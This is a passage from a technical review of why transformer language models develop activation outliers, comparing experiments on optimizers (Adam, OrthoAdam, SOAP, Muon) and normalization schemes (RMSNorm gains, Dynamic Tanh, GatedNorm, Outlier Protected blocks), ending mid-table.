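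The independent design also misaligns the blocks' axes with each other. With 1,280 coordinates, an axis of one block's weights typically has a cosine of only about 0.03 with any axis of another's, so whatever one block adds along its own axis is spread over all of the next block's coordinates. Since the heavy tails nearly vanished in this design, large outliers seem to require many blocks that add along the same axes.

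Elhage and colleagues suspected that the Adam optimizer causes outliers to align with coordinates, because it was the strongest remaining axis-dependent operation. However, they did not train any models with a different optimizer, and they acknowledged that an unidentified mechanism could be responsible.

### Replacing Adam

In later experiments with a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 under Adam but stayed near 0 under SGD with momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

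Kaul and colleagues compared four optimizers on their 130-million-parameter GPT-2. All four models had a single gain per normalization layer, no biases, and softmax-1, a modified softmax that lets attention shares sum to less than 1:

| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
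| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

RMSProp keeps Adam's running average of squared gradients but not its running average of the gradients themselves, and training with it still produced strong outliers. SGD with momentum, which keeps only the average of the gradients, produced almost none. The outliers therefore probably come from dividing by the squared-gradient averages, the step that makes Adam depend on the coordinate axes.

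SGD's poor training of transformers does not fully explain why it produces weaker outliers. A model that has learned less may not have developed outliers yet, which could explain the result for SGD without momentum, since it had by far the worst perplexity. But SGD with momentum had the best perplexity, and the 12-million-parameter models reached equal losses. In a small image classifier that learns about equally fast with either optimizer, He and colleagues found that SGD again produced weaker outliers.

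Another weakness of these comparisons is that SGD and Adam differ in more than their treatment of the axes. The SGD models needed many more steps and used a different learning rate. A better test would keep Adam and change only the axes it uses.

### Keeping Adam but changing its axes

Kaul and colleagues built such an optimizer, OrthoAdam. It draws a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ for each set of weights at the start of training and then keeps it fixed. At every step it rotates the gradient, computes Adam's usual update in the rotated axes, and rotates the result back:

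$$\bar g_t = Qg_t,\qquad \bar s_t = \mathrm{Adam}(\bar g_t),\qquad w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,Q^\top \bar s_t .$$

OrthoAdam still has preferred axes, but they no longer coincide with the coordinates. In the setting of the table above, it lowered kurtosis from 140.0 to 3.0. After the same number of steps, its perplexity was 26.8, close to Adam's 26.6. This is the cleanest evidence that Adam's choice of axes causes the alignment, because only the axes differed between the two runs.

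The paper's headline result is larger but less clean. Its abstract reports a fall in kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1. Those figures describe only the first token, in a model of 1.4 billion parameters, and the improved model used softmax-1 as well as OrthoAdam. For the other tokens, kurtosis fell from 352 to 3.0. At 130 million parameters, Kaul and colleagues also tested each change separately:

| Model | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
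|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | None | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | Softmax-1 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam alone greatly reduced the outliers at ordinary tokens but had little effect on those at the first token, which fits the distinction between outlier dimensions and massive activations. In the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam had practically no effect on either group of outliers unless softmax-1 was also used.

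This result counts against the view that Adam is the only cause. If $Q$ is uniformly random and mixes the stream coordinates of each weight matrix, OrthoAdam is equally likely to favour any direction of the stream. A large component should then point in a random direction and give a kurtosis near 3. A kurtosis of 170 means that some other part of the model or its training still favoured the coordinate axes, and the experiment does not identify which.

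Per-coordinate gains can cause outliers to align with coordinates. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and softmax-1 but gave RMSNorm one gain per coordinate, kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381. With LayerNorm, which also has per-coordinate gains, it was 188. The gains therefore have a large effect when the optimizer does not favour the coordinate axes. Under Adam, outliers develop with or without the gains, so the earlier experiments could make them look irrelevant.

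OrthoAdam also did not make all activations small. In the 350-million-parameter GPT-2 with both changes, the largest value at the first token still averaged 388 across layers, although kurtosis was only 3.1. For a vector of 1,024 coordinates with a nearly Gaussian spread, a maximum of 388 implies that a typical coordinate is above 100, so the activation vector was still long even though it no longer pointed along an axis.

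He and colleagues changed Adam's axes in another way, with an optimizer called SOAP. For a weight matrix with gradient $G$, SOAP keeps running averages of $GG^\top$ and $G^\top G$. It uses the eigenvectors of these averages, $U$ and $V$, as its axes, applies Adam to $U^\top GV$, and rotates the result back. Suppose we rotate the outputs of the weight matrix, so that $G$ becomes $QG$. The first average becomes $Q(GG^\top)Q^\top$, its eigenvectors become $QU$, and

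$$(QU)^\top(QG)V = U^\top GV .$$

SOAP's axes come from the gradients, not from how the computer stores the weights. When the weights are rotated, Adam therefore receives the same numbers as before, and its final update rotates with the weights.

In models with gain-free RMSNorm, SOAP produced much weaker outliers than AdamW. AdaFactor, which like AdamW scales each weight separately, also produced weaker outliers when it worked in rotated axes. When He and colleagues then trained a 125-million-parameter LayerNorm model with the same learning rate under both optimizers, average per-coordinate kurtosis was 61.4 with AdamW and 5.1 with SOAP.

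If one of the model's 768 coordinates were large and all the others were equal, a kurtosis of 61.4 would mean that the large coordinate accounts for about 28% of the total squared size, and 5.1 would mean about 7%. SOAP also had better perplexity, 14.80 compared with 15.40, so weaker learning cannot explain its weaker outliers. The drop in kurtosis was smaller in a model with gated attention, from 28.8 to 16.7.

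One can also weaken Adam's adjustment gradually by raising the constant $\epsilon$ in its denominator, $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, which normally only prevents division by zero. When $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced outliers at several model sizes. In a model with 7 billion parameters, it lowered peak kurtosis from over 600 to under 10 but slowed training considerably. Lower learning rates also reduced outliers, in some cases without reducing performance.

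### Evidence from larger training runs

Most of these models are tiny by current standards. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) report the main test at a larger scale in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models with the LLaMA architecture and made three changes.

The first change replaced Adam with Muon, which has no preferred axes, for most of the weights. Muon decomposes the averaged gradient matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$ and uses approximately $UV^\top$ as the update, which removes the differences in scale. The second change gave each RMSNorm a single gain. Park and colleagues still used Adam to train the embedding matrix, which holds each token's initial vector, because Muon requires a lot of compute for such a large matrix. The third change therefore inserted a learned matrix between the embeddings and the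 stream, and another before the model's final predictions, to spread any outliers over many coordinates.

After 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis (0 for a Gaussian) varied enormously between the versions:

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam, no other change | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon plus one of the other two changes | 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change |
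| All three changes | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon for most weights had little effect by itself. Each column of the embedding matrix belongs to one stream coordinate, so Adam can introduce its preferred axes through the embeddings, before the first block. When Muon trained the embeddings as well, kurtosis was much lower but still far from zero. The per-coordinate gains are a plausible source of the remainder, since that model still had them. Similarly, Kaul and colleagues found that training with OrthoAdam produced strong outliers when RMSNorm kept its per-coordinate gains.

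The model with all three changes averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks at full precision, about the same as the Adam model's 41.5. Park and colleagues then trained it on a trillion tokens, and kurtosis never rose sharply. Outliers are therefore avoidable at that scale without an obvious loss of ability. Each version in the table appears to be a single run, so the exact differences between the intermediate versions deserve less weight than the contrast between the first and last rows.

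Several developers have since adopted Muon for much larger models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it was used to pretrain GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. The results of Park and colleagues suggest that these models would still have strong outliers if they combine Muon with per-coordinate gains and Adam-trained embeddings. Measuring their stream coordinates would help test this.

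Fine-tuning experiments provide weaker evidence about the cause, because the starting model may already have outliers and an optimizer with no preferred axes has no particular tendency to rotate them off the coordinate axes. In *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), models fine-tuned with Muon had lower activation kurtosis than those fine-tuned with Adam on four of eight benchmarks, slightly higher kurtosis on two, and about the same on the other two.

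Developers can also suppress outliers without changing the optimizer or the architecture. *TWEO* describes an extra term in the training loss that reduces extreme activations from over 10,000 to under 20. This is further evidence that models can work without extreme activations, but because the term penalizes them directly, the result does not explain why they normally align with coordinates.

### Which rotations slow Adam down

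The models with rotated streams trained as well as the baseline, and OrthoAdam nearly matched Adam. But Maes and colleagues found that rotating Adam's axes can slow it considerably. These results differ because the rotations mix different weights.

They left the network unchanged, rotated its gradients before passing them to Adam, and rotated the resulting updates back. They compared four kinds of random rotation, shown here with the results for a GPT-2 model of 124 million parameters:

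| Rotation | Weights it mixes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise | Those leading into the same output neuron | None, or a slight improvement |
| Input-wise | Those leaving the same input neuron | Slower |
| Layer-wise | All those in one layer | Slower still |
| Global | All those in the network | 16% slower |

Maes and colleagues call every input and output of a weight matrix a neuron, including stream coordinates. A global rotation slowed the training of a small vision transformer by 96% but hardly affected ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Some rotations helped. When Maes and colleagues took the axes from a decomposition of each layer's gradient and updated them every 200 steps, GPT-2 learned faster than with ordinary Adam.

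In the shared-rotation model of Elhage and colleagues, the rotations cancel, so the loss is the same function of the weights as in the baseline, and Adam receives the same gradients. In the model with independent rotations, they do not cancel. Adam still updates $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, but the matrices that effectively read from and write to the stream are $W_{\text{in}}A_i$ and $B_i^\top W_{\text{out}}$, respectively.

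The rotation $A_i$ mixes weights within each row of $W_{\text{in}}$. All the weights in a row feed the same hidden neuron, so this is an output-wise rotation, which is the harmless kind. In a standard block whose MLP is four times as wide as the stream, the matrices that read the stream contain 7 of every 12 weights.

The rotation $B_i^\top$ mixes the weights within each column of $W_{\text{out}}$, all of which leave the same hidden neuron. Maes and colleagues found that this kind of rotation, called input-wise, slowed training. But they applied it to every matrix, including those that read from the stream, where it mixes weights from different hidden neurons. Elhage and colleagues rotated only the stream's side of each matrix and never mixed weights from different hidden neurons. They also judged success by looking at loss curves, so they could have missed a small slowdown.

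The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Adam seems to benefit from treating hidden neurons and layers separately, but not from treating stream coordinates separately. Maes and colleagues also found that the squared-gradient averages became more alike after a global rotation, which leaves Adam less variation to adapt to. If this account is right, the outliers are a side effect of Adam's step sizes in the stream, and one could remove them without losing the adaptivity that makes Adam fast.

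### How Adam could produce the alignment

None of these experiments fully explains how Adam's dependence on the axes produces a few enormous coordinates, and the simplest guess predicts the opposite. Suppose that adding a large constant vector to the stream in some random direction $r$ would lower the loss. Gradient descent would build up a multiple of $r$. Adam's first step changes every weight by the same amount, so it would build up a vector whose coordinates are all equally large. Such a vector has a kurtosis of about 1, well below the 3 of a random direction.

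Kaul and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In their models, the largest weights were those acting on the outlier coordinates, such as those that attention and MLP blocks use to write to them. Adam's running averages of the squared gradients were unusually small for these weights. Adam divides each weight's update by the square root of this average, so small gradients can still produce large steps.

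Normalization could be one reason for the small gradients. Let $a$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the output of a gain-free RMSNorm. The gradient with respect to its input $x$ is

$$\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \frac{xx^\top}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right)a .$$

The term in brackets removes the part of $a$ that points along $x$, because making $x$ longer does not change the normalized output. If coordinate $j$ accounts for a share $p$ of the squared length of $x$, and the entries of $a$ are random and independent with equal variance, the typical gradient for that coordinate is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-p}$, which is 0.1 when $p = 0.99$.

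Under gradient descent, the weights that write to this coordinate would then change about ten times more slowly. Adam largely cancels this slowdown because it divides by the typical size of those small gradients. An outlier coordinate can therefore keep changing at full speed even though the loss has become much less sensitive to it. But the calculation does not explain how the coordinate first became large, or why the steps should enlarge it rather than shrink it. The small gradients could also be a consequence of the outlier and play no part in its growth.

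He and colleagues split each change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate $\eta$. Kurtosis rose mainly because of the terms with higher powers, rather than the term proportional to $\eta$. This is consistent with the weaker outliers at lower learning rates, since reducing $\eta$ from 0.001 to 0.0003 makes a term in $\eta^2$ about 11 times smaller.

They also derived an identity that helps to separate the growth of large activations from their alignment. Let $X$ contain the activation vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ of $n$ tokens as rows, scaled so that the mean squared entry is 1. Then

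$$K_{\text{coord}}(X) + \frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i\neq j}\bigl(X^\top X\bigr)_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\bigl(x_\alpha^\top x_\beta\bigr)^2 .$$

The right side measures how similar the tokens' vectors are to one another, and rotating the stream does not change it. It equals $d$ if all the vectors are identical. The left side splits this total between the kurtosis and the correlations between coordinates, and the split depends on the axes. When the shared vector points in a random direction, kurtosis is only about 3 and the correlations make up nearly all the rest, but when it lies along a coordinate axis, kurtosis makes up the whole total.

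High kurtosis thus requires both similar token vectors and alignment with the axes. In a 1.2-billion-parameter LayerNorm model trained with AdamW, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 in the same layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8. He and colleagues found that this association is more complicated with optimizers that do not scale each weight separately, as one would expect if the optimizer influences the alignment.

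The identity also suggests that normalization, despite its symmetry, could matter by affecting how similar the tokens become. He et al. found much weaker outliers when they removed the usual normalization layers and kept AdamW. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of pre-norm layers and optimizers that scale each weight separately.

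## Training experiments that change or remove normalization

Adam helps explain why outliers sit on single coordinates, but not why a model develops such large values. Normalization is an obvious possible cause because it lets one coordinate affect all the others. Several teams have therefore trained models with altered normalization or almost none. Their results largely agree that normalization encourages large values, but conflict on whether a model needs those values.

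### How one large value rescales the rest

Qiu and colleagues propose that outliers serve to rescale the other coordinates by enlarging RMSNorm's divisor. Take a vector of width 4,096 whose entries all have size 1, and replace one of them with an outlier of size $a$. The divisor becomes

$$\mathrm{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac{4095+a^2}{4096}} .$$

| Outlier before RMSNorm | Divisor | Ordinary entries after | Outlier after |
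|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 64 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 45.3 |
| 640 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 63.7 |

The outlier has little effect on the normalization scale until it approaches 64, the square root of the width, because its square is added to the squares of 4,095 other entries. In a wide model, a coordinate therefore has to be much larger than the others before it noticeably rescales them.

The output still has length 64 in every row, and in the last row the outlier accounts for nearly all of it. Shrinking the other entries only weakens the signal to the next block if that block largely ignores the outlier. The tiny gains at some outlier dimensions would have this effect. Suppose the outlier makes up a share $r$ of the vector's length, and its gain is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest gain, $g_{\max}$. Qiu and colleagues prove that

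$$\mathrm{RMS}(\text{output}) \le g_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\varepsilon^2r^2} .$$

For the outlier of 640 and $\varepsilon = 0.004$, the bound is about a tenth of $g_{\max}$. If the outlier's gain is as large as the others, the bound is $g_{\max}$.

Smaller gains could achieve a constant tenfold reduction, so any benefit would have to come from differences between tokens. For example, RMSNorm gives the same output for a token whose entries are all 1 and a token whose entries are all 2. If both also have an outlier of 640, their ordinary entries come out as 0.10 and 0.20, which preserves the difference in size. A model could also make the outlier larger for some tokens than for others. Qiu and colleagues did not investigate why rescaling would help training and leave the question open.

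Their hypothesis explains why the vectors are long but not why they point along an axis. A vector of length 640 in a random direction would add only about 10 to a typical coordinate, but it would raise the divisor to the same 10.05 and shrink everything perpendicular to it as much as an axis-aligned vector of that length would. The models that Kaul and colleagues trained with rotated Adam and a modified softmax may be an example, since their first-token vectors stayed long without pointing along an axis.

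Per-coordinate gains could close the gap, because they make an outlier far easier to mute when it lies along an axis. The model can then mute it by lowering one gain. If the outlier lies along a random direction $r$, no set of gains can remove it without also shrinking the rest of the vector. The model would instead have to make every row of every matrix applied to the vector nearly perpendicular to $r$. In an attention block of width 4,096, the query, key and value matrices can have 12,288 rows in total.

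Per-coordinate gains cannot be the whole explanation, because outliers also align with the axes in models without them, where muting an axis requires adjusting as many weights as muting any other direction. The gains may still matter when the optimizer favours no axes, since Kaul and colleagues found that restoring them brought strong outliers back. Qiu and colleagues trained with Adam, so their experiments cannot separate the effect of the gains from that of the optimizer.

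Gains can also amplify coordinates instead of muting them. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that gains often reach about 100 in models with softmax attention, compared with about 2 in models with linear attention, which omits the softmax. It treats this amplification as a source of outliers. Large gains on ordinary coordinates would instead cancel the shrinkage that an outlier causes. Neither effect fits a model that uses outliers to rescale the other coordinates and then mutes the outliers.

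### Blocking or replacing the rescaling

Qiu and colleagues tested their hypothesis by training pre-norm models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Some of their changes should prevent outliers from rescaling other coordinates, while others provide a substitute for that rescaling.

Dynamic Tanh replaces the normalization layer with an elementwise function:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x)_j=\gamma_j\tanh(\alpha x_j)+\beta_j .$$

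The learned number $\alpha$ is the same for all coordinates and all tokens. Each output coordinate depends on only one input coordinate, so an outlier in one cannot shrink the others. Clipping keeps RMSNorm but caps every value in the stream at a fixed threshold.

PreAffine multiplies each coordinate by a learned multiplier before RMSNorm's division and keeps the usual gain after it. With a multiplier of 7.19, a stream value of 89 has the same effect on the divisor as an outlier of 640. GatedNorm leaves RMSNorm unchanged but multiplies each coordinate of its output by a factor between 0 and 1, which a small network computes separately for each token. Several runs also included gated attention, which lets an attention block scale down its output.

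| Change to the model | Learning rate | Peak activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
| Clipping at 100 | 0.0043 | – | Diverged |
| Clipping at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Gated attention | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipping at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0020 | 32 | 2.041 |
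| Gated attention, PreAffine | 0.0043 | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention, GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |

Dynamic Tanh nearly eliminated large values but raised the loss by 0.252, or 29% higher perplexity. (The paper gives the gap as 0.259, which is the difference from the gated-attention model.) Clipping at low thresholds made training fail unless the model had gated attention. With gated attention, even a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003, a very small increase given that the paper's title calls the mechanism "essential". Qiu and colleagues conclude that most of the instability comes from disrupting attention, and that persistent outlier dimensions contribute less.

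Clipping is also an imperfect test because it limits individual coordinates, not the length of the vector. If 200 of the model's 2,048 coordinates were at the cap of 10 and the rest had size 1, RMSNorm would still shrink the smaller ones by a factor of more than three. The gated model may therefore have kept some rescaling and lost only the ability to produce it with a few large coordinates.

The PreAffine results support the hypothesis more directly. The peak fell from 2,800 to 640 and the loss improved slightly. In a larger, 24.6-billion-parameter model, the persistent outlier dimension disappeared. Values in that model surged during the first tenth of training and then declined, as expected if the multipliers took time to grow and replace the outliers. One coordinate ended up with a multiplier of 7.19 before the division and a gain of 0.06 after it. Training made the coordinate large for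 the division and small for the next matrix, which is hard to explain unless the division itself was useful.

With GatedNorm, the gains no longer had to suppress any coordinate: the most extreme gain was 0.73, compared with 0.004 without it. Qiu and colleagues also tried a version with a single factor per token, which only rescales the whole vector. It reduced the outlier dimensions about as much as the full version, but the loss stayed close to the baseline. This is good evidence that outliers rescale the vector, but it suggests that GatedNorm's better loss comes from controlling coordinates separately, which outliers cannot do.

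Changing the MLP's activation function produced a similar pattern. SwiGLU, the usual choice, multiplies two projections of the input after passing one of them through a function with no upper limit. Replacing that function with a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1, lowered the peak from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. Once the model had gated attention and GatedNorm, the sigmoid version had a slightly lower loss than SwiGLU, 1.948 compared with 1.951. The sigmoid may therefore have raised the loss without them because it made large values harder to produce.

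In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. Converting weights and activations to 4 bits then lowered the average by 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 points without GatedNorm. With PreAffine, the same conversion lowered it by 3.2 points, even though PreAffine had halved the largest values in the residual stream. PreAffine moves outliers out of the stream, but they reappear inside the normalization layer.

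These peaks don't measure whether the stream has a privileged basis. Dynamic Tanh, PreAffine and the full GatedNorm all treat coordinates separately, so none of them is rotation-equivariant. The stream of an RMSNorm model can be rotated freely once the gains are folded, but the tanh in a Dynamic Tanh model prevents this. Dynamic Tanh therefore ties the stream more firmly to its axes than RMSNorm does, even though it removes the values that made those axes stand out.

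### Training almost without normalization

In 2024, He and colleagues had already trained transformers without the usual normalization layers and without any apparent loss of performance. Their Outlier Protected block computes

$$\hat x = x+\beta\,\mathrm{Attn}(x),\qquad x_{\text{out}}=\hat x+\beta\,\mathrm{MLP}(\alpha\hat x) .$$

The factor $\beta$ is below 1 and keeps the residual stream from growing too fast as blocks add to it. Its value is on the order of one over the square root of the depth, and it is sometimes learned during training. The optional factor $\alpha$ keeps the input to the MLP's activation function at a workable size. The block still normalizes queries and keys inside each attention head. This prevents entropy collapse, in which attention scores grow so large that each token attends to only one other token. Without this step, perplexity at 320 million parameters rose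 from 16.2 to 16.6, and training succeeded only with a numerically more stable implementation of attention.

He and colleagues compared the new block with a standard pre-norm block on a collection of books. At 100 million parameters, perplexity was 18.9 with the new block and 19.1 with the pre-norm block. Both reached 16.2 at 320 million parameters and 13.9 at 1.2 billion. In the 1.2-billion-parameter models, per-coordinate kurtosis peaked at around 20 with the new block and at over 1,000 with the pre-norm block. Loss also remained close when they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 90 billion tokens, and in a short run with 7 billion parameters.

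These results are evidence against the claim that training needs outliers for rescaling. The Outlier Protected block has no RMSNorm on the stream, so a large coordinate cannot shrink the others, and the block's factors $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for every token. However, softmax and the normalization of queries and keys still allow some rescaling inside attention.

He and colleagues explain the outliers through signal propagation, the study of how the similarity between different inputs changes from layer to layer. Their identity above implies that kurtosis can be very high only if the tokens' vectors are similar. They suspect that normalization promotes this similarity because it makes a block's output independent of the length of the stream's vectors. Doubling those vectors leaves the output of a pre-norm block unchanged but doubles the output of an Outlier Protected block, at least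 at initialization and with ReLU.

To see which changes mattered, they went from one design to the other in steps. All these models had 130 million parameters, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Where the model normalizes | Block outputs scaled down | Peak similarity between tokens | Peak kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before every block | No | 0.72 | 131.8 |
| Before every block | Yes | 0.47 | 46.4 |
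| Before every block, and on queries and keys | Yes | 0.24 | 12.7 |
| Only on the input to the query and key matrices | Yes | 0.37 | 64.0 |
| Only on queries and keys (Outlier Protected) | Yes | 0.17 | 4.3 |

Kurtosis and similarity rise and fall together. Most of the improvement came before He and colleagues removed any normalization layers. Scaling down the block outputs and normalizing queries and keys reduced kurtosis from 131.8 to 12.7 with all the usual layers in place. The further drop to 4.3 is less certain, because the 12.7 figure has a standard deviation of 10.2 between runs. The fourth row shows that removing most normalization is not enough if the queries and keys can grow.

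A more targeted experiment suggests that normalization itself raises kurtosis and similarity. When He and colleagues put a single LayerNorm back after the last block of an Outlier Protected model, both rose in the last few blocks before it but hardly changed in the earlier ones.

In training runs that compared optimizers, those that work in rotated axes, such as SOAP, made the tokens' vectors even more similar than AdamW did, yet kurtosis stayed low. Correlations between coordinates made up the difference, as the identity requires. Normalization thus seems to influence how much the tokens' vectors have in common, while the optimizer influences whether that common part is concentrated in a few coordinates.

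The two causes also add up in practice. He and colleagues trained models with 125 million parameters using each combination of block and optimizer, then converted weights and activations to 8-bit integers:

| Block | Optimizer | Average kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
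| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

Changing either the block or the optimizer prevented most of the damage from 8-bit conversion. Doing both left an increase of only 0.16.

### Moving normalization in a 7-billion-parameter model

Sun and colleagues (2026) compared four Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters each. The first used standard pre-norm. The second used sandwich normalization, which adds a second RMSNorm to each block's output before it joins the residual stream. The third used a variant of this design that normalizes only the queries and keys on the input side. The fourth used Dynamic Tanh.

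| Arrangement | Perplexity | Peak activation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 520 |
| Sandwich, with queries and keys normalized on the input side | 10.0 | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 153 |

The alternatives reduced the peak by factors of 7 to 42 without worsening perplexity. Attention sinks remained common in all four models. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations are a by-product of pre-norm, which doesn't limit how much a block can add to the residual stream.

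Sandwich normalization limits how much each block can add to a coordinate. The models have a width of 4,096, so without a gain each block's output has length 64, the square root of the width, and no coordinate can grow by more than 64 in one step. A coordinate therefore needs at least nine blocks pushing in the same direction to reach 520, unless learned gains above 1 raise the limit, as they may have done in Gemma 3.

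The size of the peak is also a poor indicator of how well a model works. Turning off weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, raised the pre-norm peak to 12,275 and worsened perplexity to 10.4. Doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens lowered the peak to 1,848 and improved perplexity to 9.5.

Sun and colleagues measured only the largest values, so their comparison covers massive activations but not outlier dimensions. Sandwich normalization could have removed the massive activations and left the outlier dimensions in place.

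### Why Dynamic Tanh fails in one study and works in the other

Dynamic Tanh made perplexity 29% worse in the experiments of Qiu and colleagues and slightly better in those of Sun and colleagues. Both teams used pre-norm baselines with RMSNorm and SwiGLU, so the explanation probably lies in the training recipe:

| | Qiu and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 billion | 7 billion |
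| Training tokens | 120 billion | 100 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 60 | 14 |
| Learning rate, RMSNorm | 0.0043 | 0.0003 |
| Learning rate, Dynamic Tanh | 0.0005 | 0.0003 |
| Perplexity change with Dynamic Tanh | +29% | −1% |

Of the differences between the two studies, the learning rate seems most likely to explain their results. Qiu and colleagues tried Dynamic Tanh at four rates, and training converged only at the lowest, 0.0005. They then compared that model with an RMSNorm model trained at a rate almost nine times higher. Sun and colleagues used the same recipe for both of their models, so both apparently trained at 0.0003, where Dynamic Tanh was stable.

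The low learning rate could therefore account for some of the 29%. In the pre-norm model of Sun and colleagues, cutting the rate from 0.0003 to 0.000075 raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8, or 17%. Qiu and colleagues do not report an RMSNorm run at 0.0005, which would show how much of their gap remains when the rates match. Their other results fit this explanation. With gated attention, Dynamic Tanh worked best at 0.002, and the gap in loss narrowed to 0.084. Adding a gate after the tanh narrowed it further, to 0.018, without any change in the rate, so the learning rate probably does not explain the whole gap.

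The shape of the tanh function may explain why high learning rates cause trouble. Its slope is 0.79 at an input of 0.5 but only 0.01 at an input of 3. If the residual stream grows sixfold, from the first value to the second, the gradient through the tanh falls by a factor of about 80, whereas under RMSNorm it would fall only sixfold. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* that Dynamic Tanh limits each block's input but does not stop the stream from growing with depth, so large inputs can push the function into its flat region. They divide each token's vector by its root-mean-square size before applying the tanh. This restores stability in their Llama models, but it also lets an outlier shrink the other coordinates again, so its success cannot settle whether rescaling matters.

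The effect of removing normalization may also depend on the amount of training data. Verma (2026), in *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters on up to 118 million tokens. In the smallest model, replacing LayerNorm with Dynamic Tanh lowered validation loss by 27.3% with 1 million training tokens, but raised it by 18.8% with 118 million. With little data, about half of the tanh inputs were in the function's flat region, which reduced overfitting by limiting what the model could memorize. With more data, overfitting was no longer the main problem, so this limit only hurt performance.

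If this pattern held in the larger studies, the penalty would be higher for Qiu and colleagues, who used about four times as many tokens per parameter. But Verma's runs used at most two tokens per parameter, so this prediction extrapolates far beyond them. Model size is a weaker explanation, because in Verma's runs on 118 million tokens the penalty did not change steadily with size and was largest at 3.78 billion parameters.

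Chance may also affect the results. Two of Verma's six runs with Dynamic Tanh in a Llama-style model failed to train. Verma traced the failures to SwiGLU, whose multiplication can produce large values that push the tanh into its flat region. When Verma replaced SwiGLU with a gated block based on another activation function, all three runs converged. Qiu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both used SwiGLU and report a single result for each configuration.

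The recipe of Sun and colleagues is also inconsistent, since it lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, or 10 billion tokens, but gives the total as 100 billion. Verma found that at 64 million parameters, a model combining Dynamic Tanh with a modified attention block performed much worse than the standard model after a short run but caught up when training lasted twice as long. A shorter run would therefore be more likely to overstate how much Dynamic Tanh hurts performance than to understate it. Training both kinds of model in the same code, across the same range of learning rates, would resolve most of these uncertainties.

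### Artifact or function

The disagreement over Dynamic Tanh is part of a wider dispute about whether outliers are an artifact of the architecture or perform a function. The two positions partly overlap. Qiu and colleagues argue that outliers perform a function, but their own models work better when GatedNorm replaces them. Sun and colleagues call massive activations an artifact, but accept that pre-norm models use them. The two groups still disagree on whether the residual stream needs any rescaling. Results with the Outlier Protected block suggest that it does not, at least up to 1.2 billion parameters.

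Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tests a different version of the artifact view. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream is both a workspace for the blocks and the source of the final prediction. If outliers arise from this double role, separating the two should remove them. Vemula's models therefore carry two streams per token. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch stream $D$, while a protected stream $C$ only accumulates selected copies of it:

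$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1}+c_\ell\,P(D_\ell) .$$

The gate $c_\ell$ lies between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone.

Outliers still appeared in $C$. In models with 290 million parameters, Vemula divided the average size of the largest coordinate by that of the median coordinate. A second figure compares the outlier's size at the first token with its average over all tokens:

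| Stream | Largest coordinate relative to median | Size at first token relative to average |
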